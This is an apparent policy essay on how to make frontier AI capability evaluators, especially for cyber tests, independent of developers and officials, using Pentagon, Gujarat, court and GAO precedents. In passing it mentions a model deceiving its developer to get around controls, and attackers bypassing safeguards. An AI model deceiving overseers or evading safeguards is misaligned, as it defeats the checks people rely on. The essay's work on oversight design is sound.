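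Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (airborne soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

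The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. This result matters most for policy, because more accurate reports would do little good if nobody acted on them.

The trial can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Either random assignment or the repeat measurements might have done little without the other. The old system in Gujarat was also very corrupt, and there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators falsify results. AI evaluators have reputations to protect and have published findings that developers disliked, so the gain from changing who pays them could be much smaller.

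Auditors in Gujarat measured a plant's pollution against a legal limit, and the regulator could punish plants that exceeded it. No such limit exists for a model's ability to break into networks, and two good evaluators might disagree about how much effort to put into eliciting that ability. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them randomly. Only a handful of organizations can test a frontier model, so random assignment might send a team that specializes in testing models for deception to evaluate a model's hacking ability.

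Repeat checks may be the easiest part of the Pentagon precedent to copy. As written, the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier finding. For a cyber test, a second team could run the same capture-the-flag tasks on the same model. The developer would have to keep the exact version the first team tested, along with its tools and safeguard settings, and give the second team access.

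## Which of the test director's protections would work for AI cyber evaluators

Nobody seems to have published a full comparison between the test director and AI evaluators. The closest is a comment in DefenseScoop by Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She connected the cut to the test office with the Pentagon's adoption of commercial frontier models, which she thought nobody had properly assessed. But her concern was what the Pentagon buys, not who should test models that everyone uses. Published proposals for AI evaluators draw on accounting, aviation, banking and nuclear power instead. Applying the director's seven protections to AI evaluators is therefore mostly inference from the law and the record, except where a named source makes the point.

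### Appointment and removal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

To give the head of the American center the test director's protections, Congress would have to create the post by law, require Senate confirmation and make the President explain any removal. It should also limit how long an acting head can serve, because the test office had only an acting director when Hegseth cut it in 2025. The White House could still remove a head after four days, as it did with Collin Burns, but it would have to give Congress a reason.

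A stronger law would let the President dismiss the head only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 made such a law hard to defend. President Trump had fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" and he alleged none of these. The Court ruled for him six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him. The Court also overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected the commissioners.

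The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* barely affects the test director, whom the President could already remove at will. It matters more for an AI evaluator with power over private companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court said an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. An evaluator that could demand a model and fine a developer for refusing would almost certainly meet that test. So the more power Congress gives an evaluator over developers, the less it can protect the evaluator's head from removal by the President.

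The Court left open the status of bodies that exercise "no part of the executive power", so an evaluator that only tests by agreement and publishes its results has a better argument, though I would not call it a strong one.

The center is part of the Commerce Department. *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent listed the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies whose protections are now in doubt. That board investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate anyone. The dissent does not settle whether the board's protections survive, but a court might reject similar protections for an AI evaluator.

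Two other routes to job protection look narrow. On the same day, the Court upheld it for governors of the Federal Reserve, but relied on the bank's distinct history, which an AI evaluator does not share. Congress could also let the Commerce Secretary appoint the center's head as an "inferior officer", an official who works under a superior appointed by the President. The Court has twice let Congress restrict the removal of such officers, but the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have put that power in question too.

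Congress can still make rules about how an agency works. The Research Service lists Senate confirmation, quorum rules and supermajority votes among the options. A quorum rule could let a President who wanted no tests block an evaluator by leaving seats empty. Reporting deadlines look more promising, since similar duties have bound the test director for decades without anyone having to prove why an official was fired.

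None of this applies to Britain, where Parliament could protect the head of UK AISI by statute. Neither a President nor a developer can fire the head of METR, but for a third-party evaluator, losing the next contract is the equivalent of dismissal. To prevent that, someone other than the developer would have to choose the evaluator, as in the Gujarat trial, or the developer would have to sign a contract that lasts several years and that it can end only for stated reasons. A federal license would give an evaluator limited protection, because the official who grants it can usually revoke it.

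### Reports, and findings too dangerous to print

An equivalent of the director's reporting rule would require the center to send each report to the Commerce Secretary and to Congress at the same time and in the same words. Congress should also require the center to post an unrestricted version by a fixed date, so that officials could not simply remove it from public view. Under such a law, the administration could not lawfully have halted the center's reports in June 2026, but it could still have told staff not to finish them. The deadline should therefore run from the day the developer supplies the model rather than the day someone signs the report.

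A third-party evaluator would need a contract that gives it control of its report's text, apart from narrow redactions. It should also disclose the conditions of the test, which evaluators have often failed to do. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described those conditions, from 0 for no information to 2 for a full account. The average was 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the developer or sponsor had selected and paid them. Seventeen of the 20 reports had no information on selection and pay. Some were developers' own reports, for which selection and pay matter less, and METR has since disclosed much more. A developer can let an evaluator publish how long it had, which version it tested and who paid without revealing any trade secrets.

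Cyber findings are harder to publish safely than the results of most weapons tests. A report on a radar's blind spot helps an enemy who faces that radar, while a full record of a model's attack may give criminals instructions that work against thousands of companies. The director's practice of writing a classified and an unclassified version would still cover most cases. The unclassified version could include the success rate, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards, which would be of little help in carrying out the attack. If the result alone would show criminals which released model to use, a short, fixed delay in publication would give the developer time to fix the safeguards. Security researchers already do this with software flaws, often allowing about 90 days.

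Secrecy also removes outside criticism, which is how evaluators find their own mistakes. S. 2938, an earlier Senate bill to set up a testing program in the Energy Department, would partly address this. Its text on congress.wiki calls for classified assessments by independent third parties where feasible, so private testers with security clearances could check results that the public cannot see.

### Access, and whether a law can compel it

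Voluntary access has worked fairly well. TVN24's *Rząd USA zacieśnia więzi z Big Techami*, a Polish report that draws on Reuters, says that the center had carried out more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards. But a developer can refuse access when it has the most to hide. A legal right of access would prevent that, and would also stop a developer from withholding its next model because of a harsh report.

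A government evaluator's right of access would have to cover the model, a version of it without safeguards, the records of the developer's own tests and the staff who ran them. It would also need a penalty. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that S. 2938 would fine developers at least $1 million a day for not taking part.

American law treats trade secrets as property, which limits what the government can do with them but probably doesn't prevent it from demanding access. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised to keep. The government owed nothing for data the company had submitted knowing the law allowed disclosure. Congress would therefore be less likely to owe compensation if it stated in advance who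 would see a model and what the evaluator could publish.

The Constitution's limits on searches may cause more delay. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court required workplace-safety inspectors to get a warrant if an employer refused them entry. The Court makes an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing, but frontier AI is not obviously one of them. In other industries, a company should generally have a chance to contest a demand before the government punishes it for refusing. A court case could easily outlast a 60-day review, so the review period should pause while the case is pending.

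These cases involved pesticides and workplaces, not software, and a court might worry more about a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. But an evaluator rarely needs to take the weights away, because it can usually run its tests on the developer's computers, as long as the developer cannot see the test questions and train the next model on them.

A third-party evaluator cannot compel a developer to do anything unless a law gives it that power, as the FRONTIER Act would for licensed verifiers. Otherwise it depends on its contract. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer supply whatever the evaluator asks for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share. To protect secrets, the developer could supervise the evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work and limit what they take offsite. Charnock and colleagues also list unannounced assessments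 as an option. These are harder for the developer to prepare for, but the evaluator still needs the developer to let it in.

### How many attempts are enough

The director's experience is most useful on control over test adequacy, because a cyber test can look impressive but prove very little. UK AISI has built a simulated network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. One version of a model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10.

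It looks as though the model became twice as good. A Wilson interval gives a range for the true success rate when there are few attempts:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The range is about 11 to 60 percent for the earlier version and 31 to 83 percent for the later one. This overlap doesn't prove that the versions are equally able, but Fisher's exact test, which compares them directly, is also inconclusive. If the two were equally able, a gap at least this large would appear about 37 percent of the time. An evaluator would need about 42 attempts with each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rise from 30 to 60 percent at the usual 5 percent threshold.

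Missing a skill altogether is a more serious mistake. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it fails all n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 10 attempts | Attempts needed to bring that chance below 5 percent |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

A model that has a one-in-ten chance of completing an attack on each attempt would fail every attempt in more than a third of ten-attempt tests. Its developer could then truthfully announce that an outside evaluator had seen no complete attack. But a criminal who could try 30 times with the same model would have about a 96 percent chance of at least one success, provided that the failures did not alert anyone.

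The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which may not be true in practice. If a faulty tool makes the model fail at step 12, it may fail there in all 29 attempts, and the result would reflect the tool rather than the model's ability. With a correlation of 0.1 between attempts, 29 attempts would give about as much information about the success rate as eight independent ones. Evaluators can reduce the problem by varying the setup and recording how many of the 32 steps the model completes each time. A model that always reaches step 30 is more dangerous than one that always stops at step 3, although both have a success rate of zero.

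The model version and safeguards tested matter as much as the number of attempts. Suppose a model would succeed one time in ten, but its safeguards make it refuse half the time. Its success rate falls to 5 percent, and the evaluator needs 59 attempts instead of 29 for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. An attacker who gets around the safeguards would still succeed one time in ten. The evaluator therefore needs to test both with safeguards, since most users will have them, and without. A developer should not be able to substitute one test for the other.

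Running more attempts will not make up for a badly chosen task. The AI Security Institute found that performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber skill, so a low score in one area does not show that a model is harmless in another. It also warned that testers can overestimate a model's ability if they refine their methods on the same tasks they use for the final test.

A government evaluator with the director's power would have to approve a written plan before a test could count, and the plan would state the number of attempts, the model version, the safeguards and the computing budget for each attempt. A third-party evaluator could get some of this power through a contract that lets it publicly call a test inadequate. Neither evaluator could say with much authority how much testing is enough. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner,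 argues that this uncertainty is a reason to license private verifiers who can develop the science quickly. The uncertainty is also a reason to let an independent evaluator decide how much testing is enough, because someone has to decide and the developer has an interest in the answer.

An evaluator's approval would have little of the director's force if the developer could release the model without it. Congress should also put the approval requirement in a statute to make it harder to waive. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, for example, created a board that can waive testing requirements that are not in law, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

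### Who may help with the test

If the rule against hiring advisers who helped develop the product were applied strictly to AI, it would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Hatheway argued more generally that there is no real enforcement if the only experts who can audit AI systems work for the regulated companies.

The test director's waiver may therefore be more useful to copy than the ban. A government evaluator could hire a former employee of a developer, publish the reason, keep that person away from the old employer's models for a year or two, and let an inspector general check the arrangement. Third-party evaluators could do the same through a common standard, but they have no inspector general and would need an outside body to check. Requiring testers to wait before taking a job with a developer would also help, if evaluators paid enough for people to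 accept the restriction.

The rule should also cover grading software. The AI Security Institute grades answers to some of its tests with language models that it has calibrated against human experts. If the grader comes from the same developer as the model under test, this is close to having the developer's own contractor score the test. A capture-the-flag task avoids this problem because an ordinary program can check whether the model found the flag. The risk is greater in long investigations, because evaluators increasingly need AI agents to read the records.

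### Staff, money and computing power

In December 2025, after the cut to the test office, Congress added a more specific protection than its earlier promise of "sufficient" staff. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense may not reduce seven named programs, including the Cyber Assessment Program, before the end of September 2027 unless the Secretary acts through the director, sends Congress a plan and waits 30 days. The law also requires enough money and people to maintain the programs during that period.

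Congress could protect a government evaluator's cyber team in the same way, by naming it and requiring a plan and a delay before any cut. A later Congress could repeal this protection, and the executive could still leave posts empty. But it would give the evaluator's supporters a month's warning, which the test office's supporters did not get in 2025.

AI evaluators also need expensive computing power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators struggling with rising computing costs and the pace of new models. Running 29 attempts instead of ten could nearly triple the cost, so a developer that controls the computing budget can limit how much the evaluator learns.

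The Pentagon requires each weapon's test to be paid for from that weapon's budget. An AI version of this rule could require each developer to pay into a common pool, and the evaluator would decide how to spend it. The government could run the pool for its own evaluator or for private ones. Either arrangement would give developers less influence over the evaluator than a fee negotiated before each test, but the people running the pool would then need protection from ministers.

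### Making the release wait

AI developers' proposals differ on whether a bad test result should stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares two that were published eight days apart. OpenAI proposed an evaluator that cannot block deployment, while Anthropic proposed a regime modeled on aviation in which the government can block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests.

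A rule based on the Pentagon's would fall between the two. The developer would have to wait until the evaluator had finished and Congress had the report, so it couldn't make a two-week test irrelevant by launching on day three. After that, a developer willing to accept bad publicity could release the model whatever the evaluator had found.

The case for letting the decision-maker overrule the tester is weaker for AI than for weapons. Congress left the final decision on weapons to officials who answer to elected leaders, but a developer that releases a model with serious cyberattack capabilities answers to its owners, while people outside the company bear much of the harm.

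A veto has problems too. Evaluators have no agreed pass mark, and a model that helps attackers may also help defenders find flaws first, so delaying its release could set defenders back. The AI Security Institute has proposed to define in advance which results would cross a danger threshold. Until such thresholds exist, an official who could block a release would be using broad personal judgment, and a President could press that official to block a disfavored company's model. A compulsory wait with a firm deadline is a more limited power and harder to abuse.

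A third-party evaluator can get this protection only through a law or a contract. Without either, it could insist that the developer state in its system card if the testing was unfinished at release.

### Where weapons are a poor guide

The Pentagon pays for the weapons it tests, so a program office depends for its funding on the department that employs the tester. An AI developer needs nothing from an evaluator unless a law or a customer requires an evaluation. The government is a large customer and could require evaluations in its contracts. A bipartisan Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Defense to set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). By May 2026 the Pentagon had authorized eight AI vendors for its most secret networks, according to War on the Rocks. Many developers would therefore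 risk losing government business if they refused an evaluation.

But a buyer can behave like a program office. The Pentagon's strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time for a hard test. A procurement rule also covers only what the government buys, so it would not reach a developer willing to forgo government sales.

Weapons also change more slowly than AI models. War on the Rocks argues that testing once and then deploying is obsolete because models change constantly. The Pentagon has the same problem with its own systems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that both established and newer test methods rest on assumptions that AI agents weaken by design.

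The director's approach of one large test before one large decision therefore needs changing. A report on a model should apply only to the version and tools the evaluator tested. The AI Security Institute suggested testing again after major updates, after a developer adds a tool such as web search, and when outsiders find a better way to draw out a model's abilities. Quick automated tests could cover small changes and show when a longer test is needed. Somebody independent would have to decide what counts as a small change, since a developer could otherwise avoid a longer test by splitting a large change into small ones.

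An AI model can also be dangerous before release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Stored missiles don't launch themselves, so Congress never had to give the director a say over weapons in storage. An AI evaluator, however, needs access before the developer starts using a model widely inside the company. The FRONTIER Act is a step in that direction. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, three of its four triggers for a "critical safety incident" require no harm, and one is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls.

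An evaluator with internal access is also a source of risk. AI evaluators need a closed network, because a test of hacking skill may otherwise turn into a real intrusion. The developer's security staff will sometimes be right to stop a test, but they should have to record the reason and let the evaluator report it.

### An evaluator that answers to Congress

Congress could avoid presidential control by putting the evaluator in the legislative branch, where GAO is. The President cannot dismiss GAO's head, the Comptroller General, who serves a single 15-year term. Congress can do so only through impeachment or a joint resolution for specified causes. *Slaughter* concerned officials who exercise the President's power, so it should not affect this arrangement. An evaluator with the same legal position could have kept publishing when the administration stopped the center's reports.

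A congressional evaluator would have weaker powers in exchange for that freedom. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give the job of executing a law to an officer whom Congress can remove. The evaluator could therefore test and report, but it could not fine a developer or block a release. If a developer refused to supply a model, the evaluator would probably have to ask a committee for a subpoena. Committees can issue subpoenas for information they need to write laws, but a developer could fight one in court until the model was out of date.

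The executive branch would still have some influence through secrecy, as when defense officials blocked GAO's F-35 report in 2026. Congress can also threaten an office that reports to it. In 1995 it closed its own Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science, by ending its funding. Members whose districts depend on a developer's data centers might dislike an unfavorable report about that developer as much as a minister would.

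British law would allow a stronger version. The head of the National Audit Office is an officer of the House of Commons and can be removed only if both Houses vote for it. Parliament could create a similar post for AI evaluation. Britain has no equivalent of *Bowsher*, so Parliament could also give the post power to demand access, though a later Parliament could take that power away.

In the United States, it may be more practical to let the center run the tests and give GAO a standing duty to check them. GAO would review the plans, the raw results and any changes officials made to a report, much as it examined the test director's work in 13 case studies. It already has a general right to federal agencies' records, so it would need little new power over private companies. GAO could not repeat the tests without the models, but an official who wanted to soften a finding would know that auditors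 outside the President's control would read both versions.
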